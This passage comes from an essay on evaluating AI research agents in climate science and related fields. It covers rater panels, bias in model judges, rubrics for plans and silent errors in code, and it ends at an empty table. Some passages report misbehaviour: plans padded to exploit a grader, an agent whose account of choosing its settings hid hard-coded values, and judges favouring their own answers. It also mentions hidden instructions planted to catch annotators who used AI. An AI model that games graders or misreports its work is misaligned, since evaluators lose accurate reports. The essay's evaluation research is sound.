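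Such a panel is also slow. The answers were from December 2024, the experts graded them in early 2025, and the manuscript is dated November 2025. By then, several panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the method is laborious and expensive and doesn't scale to other fields or newer models.

### How many raters, and who scores what

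Suppose different experts' scores for the same output have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average of three raters then has a standard error of 0.46 (0.8 divided by the square root of 3). With five raters the standard error is 0.36, and with twelve it is 0.23. If a very large panel would score an output 3.8 on average, three raters would still average 4 or more about one time in three, and twelve raters about one time in five. Each added rater reduces the error by less than the one before, and adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that every rater makes.

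Having every rater score every task is fairest, because a harsh rater then affects all tasks equally. But at half an hour per task, EarthLink's 36 tasks would take each rater 18 hours. As a compromise, everyone could score a small common set and share out the rest. With five raters, eight common tasks and three raters for each of the other 28, each person would score about 25 tasks. The organisers could use the common tasks to estimate how strict each rater is and adjust the other scores.

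Raters also need practice with the rubric. They can score a few sample outputs, compare results and discuss what separates a 3 from a 4. For EarthLink's plans, they would have to agree on how thin the reasons for a choice must be before the score drops to 3. The samples must come from outside the test, or the raters will have discussed outputs they are supposed to score alone.

Hiding the system's name achieves little when every output comes from the same agent, as in the EarthLink evaluation. Blinding is useful only if the organisers mix in work by people or other systems, all in the same format.

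### The Kavli IPMU study: human and AI proposals in one pile

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, mixed human and AI work in this way. The group, led from Kavli IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute at the University of Tokyo, started with eight research projects on subjects from radio galaxies to the laser treatment of telescope parts. An expert supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each project.

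A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page proposal without AI help. Between June and September 2025, a student from outside the specialty gave the same material and a fixed prompt to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and took the first answer from each. This produced 32 proposals, 8 by people and 24 by AI. All followed one template, with at most five steps and under 300 words on methods. The team had ChatGPT correct typing and grammar mistakes in the human proposals so that the mistakes wouldn't reveal which proposals people had written.

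Four human reviewers read all 32 proposals. They were faculty members or senior postdocs with a general knowledge of the area, much like a grant panel. For each proposal, they first guessed whether a person or an AI had written it, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity and structure, choice of methods, resource planning, and feasibility. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did both tasks with the same rubric. The table shows the average scores.

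| Who wrote the proposals | Four human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researchers | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

Human reviewers gave AI proposals an average score of 3.51 and human proposals 3.52. AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. Both groups gave the human proposals similar scores, so nearly all of the difference between the groups comes from how they scored the AI proposals.

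The tie in the human scores is uncertain because it rests on eight human proposals, whose average has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The human reviewers preferred the human proposal in five of the eight projects. One thin proposal, about black-hole binaries, scored only 2.4, and without it the human average would rise to about 3.7. Mixing in human work therefore gives a fair comparison only if the people put in a normal effort. Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human proposal and the AI's lead over it. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a weak human proposal automatically widens it.

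The blinding only partly worked. The human reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of the AI proposals and 72 percent of the human ones. They took prose that looked "too clean" and round-number timelines as signs of AI, and specific citations and odd jargon such as "donuts" as signs of a person. But they often drew opposite conclusions from the same feature, and one reviewer guessed "AI" just because they had already picked two humans. The two AI reviewers identified all 32 correctly.

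The human reviewers guessed the author before scoring, so any prejudice about AI writing could have affected their scores. Asking for the guess last would be safer. The team tried that order only with another AI reviewer, which still scored the AI proposals a point higher (4.51 against 3.50). The four human reviewers were also co-authors of the paper. They hadn't built any of the systems, so they were independent of the developers, but they knew what the study was testing.

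Liu and colleagues call the AI reviewers' higher scores a bias. This treats the human scores as the standard, since nobody carried out the projects to see which plans were better. The scores for each criterion offer some support for calling it a bias. The AI reviewers' preference was largest, at 1.1 to 1.2 points, for clarity and resource planning, where a tidy layout and a long list of tools can earn points. It was about 0.6 to 0.75 points for methods and feasibility, which take more subject knowledge to judge. The human reviewers had noticed irrelevant tools in some of the plans they thought were AI-written, but the AI reviewers may have followed the rubric's wording closely and rewarded the lists.

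### Do senior experts judge better?

Senior scientists are scarce and expensive, so it matters whether their scores are better than junior researchers' scores. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, compared journal editors and editorial board members with doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in management studies. They took 120 recent papers, 30 from each of four tiers of journal, and reduced each to a pitch containing only its research question and theory. The raters guessed each paper's tier, so random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

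| | Editors and board members | Junior researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 48 | 174 |
| Ratings in total | 384 | 2,530 |
| Average ratings per pitch | 3.2 | 21.1 |
| Average individual accuracy | 36.2% | 31.7% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 41.6% (89 pitches) | 40.8% (103 pitches) |

The majority votes leave out ties, which were common among the experts because so few of them rated each pitch. When the team drew random groups of juniors as small as the expert panels, the juniors' votes were about as accurate as the experts'. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict who would be right.

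This is a reason not to choose raters by job title, but it doesn't show that any doctoral student can score a climate agent. The correct answer was the journal's tier, which also depends on how well the study was done, and the pitches left out methods and results. Specialist knowledge is probably more helpful for finding definite faults, such as a wrong unit or a badly chosen simulation. Organisers can test this by slipping in a few outputs with known faults, such as an El Niño analysis that doesn't remove the warming trend, and checking which raters mark them down.

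Raters in the study received 100 yuan (about 14 US dollars), access to a research tool, or both. Gong and colleagues excluded juniors who spent less than a minute per pitch. An agent's plan, code and figures take far longer to inspect, so a small flat fee is likely to lead to hurried scores.

### Model judges as substitutes

*ClimateAgent* used OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a human panel, to produce the scores that put the newer climate agent ahead of GitHub Copilot. GPT-4o compared each report and its figures with a reference report and gave marks out of 10 for readability, scientific rigour, completeness and visual quality, which produced the headline score of 8.32. Using a model avoided raters with a career interest in the result, but the developers chose the model, and three graduate students among the co-authors had designed the tasks.

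Using a model judge saves many hours of rating. Three systems working on 85 tasks produced up to 255 reports. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 64 hours to read them all, and three raters would need about 190 hours in total. A model judge can also score every output, so no system gets a stricter judge than another, and the team can rerun it whenever the agent changes. The superconductivity panel could not keep up with new models in this way.

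But model judges have known biases. They can favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and their own answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with a response's raw length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. People seem better at telling a long answer from a long-winded one. Averaging several judges' scores reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. In the Kavli IPMU study, all four AI reviewers preferred AI-written proposals, so a panel of the four would have preferred them too.

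Hiding names helps with human raters but does little to reduce a model's preference for its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the effect by only about eight percent. Removing the rubric did not weaken this preference either, so a better rubric is unlikely to eliminate it. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family. Liu and colleagues found no such family preference, since both of their main AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest average scores, but comparing averages is a less direct test.

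In the climate comparison, all three systems ran on GPT-5, which, like the judge, was made by OpenAI. A bias toward OpenAI's models could have raised all three scores, so it is a poor explanation for the new agent's lead, though it could still have inflated the 8.32.

Leniency is also a problem for any evaluation with a threshold. Gong and colleagues gave their 120 pitches to 11 leading models of early 2026, which averaged 31.1 percent, about the same as a single junior researcher. Six of the models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in one tier. Detailed instructions helped modestly, but training on 4,479 pitches labeled with their tiers helped much more, and the best trained model reached 59.2 percent. However, that model had learned what journals publish, which isn't the same as what is correct. Hardly any teams that evaluate research agents have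 thousands of expert-scored outputs to train on.

### Checking a judge against experts

For the ClimateAgent paper, human experts also scored the reports as a check on GPT-4o's scores. The average gap between the experts' scores and GPT-4o's was 0.33 points for drought, 0.43 for heat waves, 0.48 each for sea-surface temperature and tropical cyclones, and 0.55 for extreme rainfall. The gap was 1.92 points for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain.

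The team looked at two of the atmospheric-river reports to find out why. In one, the text read well, but the map left out the main band where these rivers are most frequent. The team concluded that the judge may give too much weight to coherent text, while experts penalise a missing or physically implausible pattern more heavily. The agent led Copilot by only 0.54 points on these tasks, so GPT-4o's scores are weak evidence for a lead there. On tropical cyclones the lead was 5.2 points, so an average gap of half a point hardly matters.

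*ClimateAgent* gives the size of these gaps but not their direction, so a reader can't tell whether the judge was too generous. It also omits the number of experts. Small gaps can make a judge look better than it is when most scores are close together. If every report deserved between 8 and 9, a judge that gave them all 8.5 would always be within half a point of the right score, but it wouldn't distinguish better reports from worse ones.

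The direction of a judge's error matters most when a threshold decides the result. Suppose experts give ten outputs 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6, and a model judge scores each one 0.3 higher. The average gap is small, and the judge ranks the outputs in the same order as the experts. But if an output needs at least 4 to pass, five pass on the experts' scores and eight on the judge's.

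A useful check of an AI judge compares its pass counts and average scores with the experts', separately for plans, code and figures. The sample should include every level of difficulty and every system, with extra outputs near the pass threshold and some work by humans to test whether the judge prefers AI writing. At least two experts should score each output, because a half-point gap between the judge and the experts means little if the experts differ from each other by that much. If the team uses the expert scores to improve the judge's instructions, it needs a fresh set of expert-scored outputs for the final check.

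Evaluators can then use the results to divide the work between the judge and the experts. ClimateAgent recommends some expert auditing for tasks that depend heavily on figures. For its own benchmark, that would mean sending the atmospheric-river maps to specialists first, because the judge and the experts disagreed most on those.

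## Scoring the research plan

An EarthLink plan names the datasets, the steps for preparing them, the calculations and the figures to draw. The agent writes its code from it, so a mistake in the plan usually carries through to the results.

### What a rater looks for

Guo and colleagues used a single planning score for clarity, rigour and feasibility. Vague methods, missing key steps and misunderstood concepts all lowered the score, so a rater has to check several separate things to reach it. The faults in this table are invented but typical of climate analysis.

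| Aspect | What the rater checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the question | The plan answers the request and respects its limits | Ranks models on global rainfall when the user asked about regions |
| Data | The datasets contain what the question needs | Estimates climate sensitivity from a simulation of the recent past |
| Method | The calculation measures the right quantity | Counts all grid cells equally, although cells near the poles cover less area |
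| Order of steps | Each step has the inputs it needs | Compares models cell by cell before moving them to a common grid |
| Feasibility | The data, time and computing power are available | Calls for daily data when the library holds only monthly and annual data |
| Reasons | The plan explains choices that affect the result | Sets a cut-off without explaining it |

A rater can check whether a plan fits the question by reading it next to the request. Checking the data requires knowing the archive, and checking the method requires working through the analysis mentally. Missing steps are especially hard to spot because the rater has to know beforehand what a complete plan would contain.

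### Two plans for one El Niño question

The two candidate El Niño plans in the supplement to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* have different faults. Plan 1 never removes the long-term warming trend. Plan 2 does, but it separates eastern from central events by a difference of only 0.1 °C.

Plan 1 looks careful. It gives a numerical threshold for every decision and reports how many mixed events it left out. Its formula for ranking the models gives 60 percent of the weight to the pattern of warming and 40 percent to the strength of the events. It also recommends resampling the events 1,000 times to put error bars on the results.

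It also tells the agent to calculate the average temperature for each calendar month over 1980–2014 and subtract it. This removes the seasons but not the long-term trend, though the two steps can be confused because both produce "anomalies", or departures from normal. Suppose the ocean warmed by 0.2 °C per decade, or 0.7 °C over the 35 years. Anomalies would then be about 0.35 °C too low at the start of the period and about 0.35 °C too high at the end. A late winter only 0.2 °C warmer than normal for its time would come out at 0.55 °C and count as an El Niño, while an early winter 0.8 °C warmer than normal would come out at 0.45 °C and not count. Climate models also warm at different rates, so the error would differ between models and distort the ranking the user asked for.

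Plan 2 puts two events with differences of +0.1 °C and −0.1 °C in opposite groups, even though they are nearly alike. The plan states its cutoff, so a rater can see this fault and object to it. The plan also classifies the events by a second method as a check, which makes the fault less serious.

EarthLink's 2025 rubric doesn't settle either plan's score. Plan 2 has the sound structure of a 4, but its weak cut-off affects the results, so a strict rater might give it a 3. A rater who notices Plan 1's missing step can't give it a 4, because that level allows only flaws that don't affect the outcome. The closest match is a 3, but that level describes thinly justified plans, and no level describes a thorough plan that lacks one essential step.

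A rater who overlooks the omission might well give plan 1 a 5. If one of three raters notices it, the scores could be 5, 5 and 3, which average 4.3. If two notice, the average falls to 3.7. Whether the plan reaches 4 would then depend on whether one more rater notices the omission. A rubric item written for this task, such as "Does the plan remove the warming trend before it identifies events?", would make all three raters look for the step.

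### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Writing rubric items by hand for every task is slow. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had language models extract them from thousands of papers. They wanted to train a model to write better research plans without carrying out each plan to test it.

One model read a paper, wrote a research goal describing the problem its authors had faced, and listed 15 criteria for a good plan. Another model cut the list to ten. A plan meets a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines. That part must cover everything in the criterion, be specific, contain no overlooked flaws, give reasons, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problems and fit the rest of the plan. The score is the share of criteria met.

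To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 research goals. Each goal had one plan from the model before training and one from after, and three experts compared the two. At 45 minutes per comparison, this took 225 hours. In a pilot, the team had caught one annotator using a language model, so they hid instructions in white text that would expose anyone who pasted the task into one.

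The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of the comparisons. Its plans averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's, on a scale where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. Three model judges (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) also compared the plans, and the last two columns show how closely their choices matched the experts' majority vote. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

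| Criterion | Experts preferring the trained model's plan | Judges' agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77% | 78–84% | −0.09 to 0.33 |
| Soundness | 73% | 70–81% | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Clear to carry out | 44% | 50–66% | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 36% | 63–73% | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Likely outcome | 73% | 55–79% | −0.05 to 0.41 |

Training made the plans more thorough but more complicated and, if anything, less clear. EarthLink's single planning score would not show this trade-off. Goel and colleagues traced part of the problem to the small model that graded plans during training. After a certain point, its scores kept rising while a stronger judge's did not, and the plans were filling up with unnecessary detail. The human reviewers in the Kavli IPMU study had likewise noticed irrelevant tools in plans they thought were AI-written.

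Judges and experts agreed least often on clarity. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, gives a different order because the experts chose the trained model's plan so often on requirements and soundness that a judge could match them most of the time by always choosing it. After this correction, agreement is low on every criterion, and Claude did slightly worse than chance on two.

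The judges agreed much more on some of the seven guidelines than on others. Kappa was 0.57 to 0.63 for whether a plan covered everything in a criterion, but only 0.20 to 0.34 for whether it had overlooked a flaw and 0.17 to 0.25 for needless cost. Such judges tend to disagree about flaws like a missing trend removal unless the rubric names them.

Experts were also much more lenient than the judges. They were told to be strict, but still found that the trained model's plans met 80 percent of the criteria. The three judges' scores averaged 31 percent on the full set of test goals. On a separate set, Claude graded model-written summaries of each paper's own solution and found that they met only 24 percent of the criteria, largely because they left out details. Percentages from different graders therefore can't be compared.

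Some criteria are too easy to meet. One research goal asked for a fully automated and scalable way to improve software documentation, and two of its ten criteria required the plan to be automated and scalable. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 to 34 percent of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone, so a plan could earn points by repeating the request. It reduced this share to 3.7 percent by taking the question from a paper's aims and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments.

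### When a different plan is just as good

In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) grade research plans against the plan that a published paper followed. They chose 200 leading machine-learning papers published after the tested models' training data ended. A language model extracted the basic idea from each abstract and the research plan from the full paper. The team then generated yes/no questions from each plan in five sections: introduction, literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. The tested model is given only the idea and writes its own plan. Its score is the share of questions the plan satisfies in each section, averaged over the five sections.

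Two sound plans for the same idea can use different data or measures. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and try to limit the questions to broad choices that any reasonable plan should address.

Their own example shows that this only partly works. One paper studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, and set out to measure how much worse the model's answers become under a jailbreak. GPT-5's plan got a point for defining a measure of accuracy under attack, which any plan would need. It lost a point for not analysing whether accuracy falls more on harder tasks. It had instead suggested, as an option, comparing step-by-step answers with short ones. Analysing difficulty would be a good addition, but a study could answer the original question without it.

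Eight researchers rated how well the questions covered the essential parts of a plan, and their average ratings for each section ranged from 4.0 to 4.75 out of 5. Those ratings don't show whether any question penalises a good alternative. Goel and colleagues tested this more directly by asking experts whether each criterion was necessary, and the experts judged 84 percent to be so. At that rate, a good plan that took another route could lose one or two points on a ten-item rubric. A rubric could let raters mark such items "solved another way" and give a reason, though the extra option would probably lower their agreement.

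With a one-line prompt, GPT-5 scored 62 percent, o4-mini 46 percent and GPT-4.1 35 percent. The 2025 version of EarthLink uses o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and its successor uses GPT-5. The gap is a reason to expect better plans from the newer system, although the tasks come from a different field. Almost every model did worst on literature. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also scored higher when they could write longer plans, since a longer plan has more chances to mention what a question covers.

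Two annotators who graded 30 of the plans gave the same answer to 88 percent of the questions (kappa 0.77). Model judges were more lenient than these annotators, but in the co-scientist study they were far stricter than the experts. The difference probably comes from the grading rules. Most of Huang and colleagues' questions are about whether a plan contains something, while Goel and colleagues' judges had to mark a criterion as failed if they found any weakness in how the plan handled it.

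### What happens when people carry out the proposals

All these scores are opinions about work that nobody has done yet. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such opinions by having researchers carry out proposals that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Each proposal described a research idea about language models, with a method and planned experiments. Experts had written some, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others.

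For the new study, 43 researchers each picked a topic and received a random idea on it. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI one, but they didn't know which kind they had. Each had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the work.

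| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas at the start but lower on every measure at the end. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the much larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. Differences in effort don't seem to explain that drop. Researchers spent fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

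The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. Some of these faults were already in the proposals. Six AI ideas had also included evaluations by people, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

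Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated. A high score for a proposal was therefore a poor guide to how the project would turn out, at least for these ideas, which all concerned new ways of prompting language models.

The gap between plan scores and result scores may be smaller for EarthLink. Most of its tasks apply established methods to existing data, so there is less doubt that the methods will work. Because EarthLink carries out its own plans, its developers could measure the gap with much less human work than Si and colleagues, whose researchers worked about 4,400 hours in total. Raters would score each plan before seeing any code or figures, and the team would then compare those scores with the scores for the results. If raters see everything at once, an attractive figure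 may raise their opinion of the plan, and the plan score will seem to predict the results better than it does.

### Better designs, weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, on a benchmark called SnyderBench. Each model read summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates in the field and AI judges compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They decided which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important.

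GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in 9 percent of comparisons. Almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder, and nearly all those released since have done better. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in other ways too. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected.

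But the new models mostly failed to choose better questions than Snyder. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or that the quality of a question may be too vague for anyone to judge reliably, since the human graders did not consistently agree on it. However, if the graders simply disagreed, the models would win about half the comparisons, so winning clearly fewer suggests that at least some graders share a preference.

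*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) got better agreement by having experienced AI safety researchers compare pairs of proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. It kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about. Even so, estimated agreement between people on the 92 remaining pairs was 77 percent, where guessing would give 50. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time.

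The design result on SnyderBench is strong evidence that current models can write convincing plans, but weaker evidence that the studies would succeed, because only Snyder's designs had already worked with real data. EarthLink's planning score also covers only the design. Because the user supplies the question, a plan can earn a 5 even if the study isn't worth doing.

### Why planning may score highest

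EarthLink's raters scored planning above code and figures, perhaps because errors in a plan are harder to find. A crash or a wrong unit on an axis is easy to see, but to find the missing step in the El Niño plan, a rater has to work through the analysis.

This explanation still needs testing. It has some support, since reviewers noticed more faults once the experiments had run and judges agreed poorly on overlooked flaws. But planning may simply have been EarthLink's strength. The system combined several drafts and could draw on a library of earlier expert-approved plans, and writing a plan is close to what language models do best.

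A test could plant one fault in each of a set of outputs that experts have already checked and found sound. Some plans would leave out trend removal, some scripts would leave it out even though their plans call for it, and some figures would have the wrong unit on an axis. Raters who don't know about the faults would score these outputs and record how long they took. Comparing plans with scripts would be the most informative, because the scientific error is the same in both. If scores drop less when the step is missing from the plan than when it is missing from the script, part of planning's lead probably comes from faults that raters overlook. If the drops are equal, EarthLink's plans may really have been better than its code.

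## Scoring the code

Each rater gives EarthLink's scripts a single code score, and that score has to answer four questions at once:

1. Does the code run to the end and produce every file the task needs?
2. Does the code do what the plan says?
3. Is the result scientifically right?
4. How much repair did the code need before it ran?

The run log shows whether the code finished running and how often the agent had to fix it. A rater has to read the code and the plan side by side to check whether they match. Correctness is the hardest to judge because neither the log nor the plan contains the right answer.

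### How one score blurs the four answers

In Guo and colleagues' rubric, code with correct results scores a 4 instead of a 5 if it needed more than 15 rounds of debugging. The four invented scripts below show how this affects the scores.

| Script | Runs | Follows the plan | Result | Debugging rounds | Likely code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Right | 1 | 5 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Right | 18 | 4 |
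| C | Yes | No, it skips a step | Wrong | 0 | 5 if the rater misses the skipped step, 3 or lower otherwise |
| D | Yes | Yes, but the plan is wrong | Wrong | 0 | Unclear |

Scripts A and B give a scientist the same result, but B scores a point lower. If the rater doesn't notice that script C skips a step, C scores higher than B, even though C's result is wrong. The lost point can also decide whether a task passes. If the plan scores 4.2 and the figures score 3.6, the average is 3.93 with a 4 for the code and 4.27 with a 5, so the point matters when the pass mark falls between those averages.

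A score could reasonably count repair rounds, because each one uses computing time and a script with 18 patches may break as soon as someone changes the period or the variable. But the user receives only the final script, and the number of rounds depends partly on the system's settings. In the 2026 version, which allows 30 rounds, a success that took 25 might have been a failure under a stricter limit.

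Script D could faithfully implement an El Niño plan that omits the step of removing the warming trend. If raters mark the script down, the agent loses points twice for one mistake, but otherwise code with a wrong result gets a high score. Raters can avoid this problem by answering the four questions separately, recording that the script follows the plan, that the result is wrong, and that the plan caused the error.

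### A wrong answer without an error message

A silent error produces the "plausibly wrong" output that Guo and colleagues warn about. One of the simplest silent errors in climate analysis is averaging grid cells without accounting for their size.

Suppose a task asks how much the planet has warmed, and the data have one value for every degree of latitude and longitude. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a cell at 60° north covers only half the area of a cell at the equator. The correct formula is:

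global mean = sum of (cell area × cell value) ÷ sum of cell areas

A script that takes a plain average gives every cell the same weight. The warming figures in this table are invented, but the shares of cells and area are real.

| Latitude, both hemispheres | Share of cells | Share of area | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 33.3% | 50.0% | 0.8 °C |
| 30–60° | 33.3% | 36.6% | 1.1 °C |
| 60–90° | 33.3% | 13.4% | 2.3 °C |
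| **Global mean, plain average** | | | **1.40 °C** |
| **Global mean, weighted by area** | | | **1.11 °C** |

The plain average is 26 percent too high because it counts the fast-warming polar regions two and a half times as much as it should. Both the plain average and the correct one are believable. A map of the warming looks the same either way, since drawing it involves no averaging, and a graph of the global mean over time still rises.

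The same mistake would be obvious if the script averaged actual temperatures. With 25 °C, 10 °C and −15 °C in the three zones, the plain average is 6.7 °C and the correct mean is 14.2 °C. A climate scientist would immediately reject 6.7 °C. So whether an error is silent depends on both the code and what the rater already knows about the answer.

To catch the error in the warming figure, a rater has to open the script, find the line that takes the average and check that it weights by cell area. EarthLink may do the averaging in its data-preparation recipe instead, so the rater has to read both files. The rater can also recompute the mean independently from the processed data, or quickly check the script by running it on artificial data with the value 1 beyond 60° latitude and 0 everywhere else. A correct script returns 0.134 and the faulty one returns 0.333.

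### How repair turns crashes into silent errors

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) tested language models on river and land-water data and found that silent errors were common. The seven tasks ranged from summarising river-gauge records to a 23-step evaluation of the water cycle in six river basins. Each of six models tried every task four times by writing its own Python script and four times using the team's ESFlow framework, where a model can only choose and connect tools from a library of 24 that experts have validated.

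The team compared the numbers from each run with a reference result. A silent failure was a run that finished with plausible output but numbers that differed from the reference. An obvious failure was one that any specialist would reject immediately. When a run crashed, the model received the error message and had up to three attempts to repair its work.

| Outcome of 168 runs | Own script, first attempt | Own script, after repair | ESFlow, first attempt | ESFlow, after repair |
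|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

Repair got 61 crashed scripts to finish, but only six of them gave the right answer, and 39 became silent failures, with plausible but wrong results. The model can use an error message to fix a crash, but a mistake such as a missing area weight doesn't stop the program. Before repair, 9 of the 36 plausible-looking results were right (25%). Afterwards, 15 of 81 were right (19%), so a plausible result was slightly less likely to be correct.

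This is a better reason to record debugging than the inconvenience of waiting. But deducting a point for debugging penalises correct scripts that needed repair and doesn't help raters find incorrect ones. Organisers could instead report the number of debugging rounds separately and ask raters to read heavily repaired scripts more closely.

Some of the silent failures were small. GPT-5 produced a polished figure of the water balance in six basins, with averages within 1 to 2 percent of the reference. Its script did not account for how much of each coastal cell is land, so areas of ocean pulled the averages towards zero. Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if its numbers matched the reference exactly, so a 1 percent error counted the same as a 50 percent one. This rule also makes no allowance for other methods that an expert might accept. The reference came from a hand-built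 workflow, which probably favoured ESFlow. The models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may well produce fewer silent failures.

The models often made the same mistakes. On one task, five of the six averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths them out. Checking one model's answer against another's would often have confirmed the wrong answer. A model judge may make the same mistakes, which is one more reason to have a specialist read the code.

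Raters still need to check the settings when an agent uses validated tools. All eight silent failures with ESFlow came from o4-mini, which EarthLink also used in 2025. On longer tasks, o4-mini repeatedly took "1985–1989" to mean only 1985 and 1989. EarthLink also uses an established package to prepare its data, so its raters need to check the dates and variables it requests as well as the code it writes.

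### Careful work with a wrong result

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, September 2026) measured separately how well agents worked and whether they got the right answer. Its 16 tasks, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through an 800-frame film, were built from published biology studies. Each agent received the raw images and a biologist's request. A program compared the agent's output files with the study's data or expected patterns and gave an outcome score from 0 to 1.

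A model judge gave a separate process score, based on yes/no items about how the agent had worked. One item, for example, covers whether the agent measured the raw data or an image with enhanced contrast. The rubric has 105 items, of which 49 to 75 apply to a given run. Critical items have a weight of 3, major items 2 and minor items 1. The process score is the weighted share of items passed, excluding any the judge could not decide.

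To check the judge, a cell biologist who was one of the paper's authors reviewed 20 runs that covered all 16 tasks and six agents. The expert worked from folders that didn't include the judge's decisions. Of the 1,273 items, the expert answered yes to 767, answered no to 318, and skipped 188 (15 percent) because the folder didn't contain enough evidence or the item didn't apply.

The judge and the expert both gave a verdict on 922 items and agreed on 87 percent of them. The judge passed 27 percent of the items that the expert failed (68 of 251), but failed only 7 percent of those that the expert passed (48 of 671). On items about choosing and using tools, it passed half of those the expert failed. Pan and colleagues found that the judge tended to accept an agent's account of how it had chosen its settings, even when the values were hard-coded.

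Even when the expert replaced the judge, process scores showed no clear relationship to outcome scores. Five of the 20 runs had outcome scores below 0.1, meaning their results were almost completely wrong or missing, yet the expert gave them process scores of 0.74 to 0.82. Across all 20 runs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship. A modest link is still possible because the sample is small and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.48 to 0.31, but the process score was clearly no substitute for checking the result.

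This gap shows that an agent can do almost everything on a list of good practice and still get the central measurement wrong. Runs failed only 4 percent of the critical items. They failed far more often on conveniences, such as a gallery comparing different settings, which was missing from all 20 runs, or a draft legend for each figure, which was missing from 17. Giving more weight to the items about method didn't link the scores to the outcome either. The gap doesn't show that experts can't recognise a wrong answer. They scored individual steps, not the overall result, and the review folders left out the raw images because of their size.

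The rubrics in ScienceAgentBench separated good programs from bad ones in 2024, partly at the data-loading stage. Agents now rarely fail at that stage, so the same kind of rubric is less informative. EarthLink's rubric refers to correct final results, which should tie its code scores more closely to correctness, but only if the raters check those results.

Three of the failed runs show what such a check would involve. The process scores here are the model judge's.

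| Agent and task | Process score | What went wrong | How a rater could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
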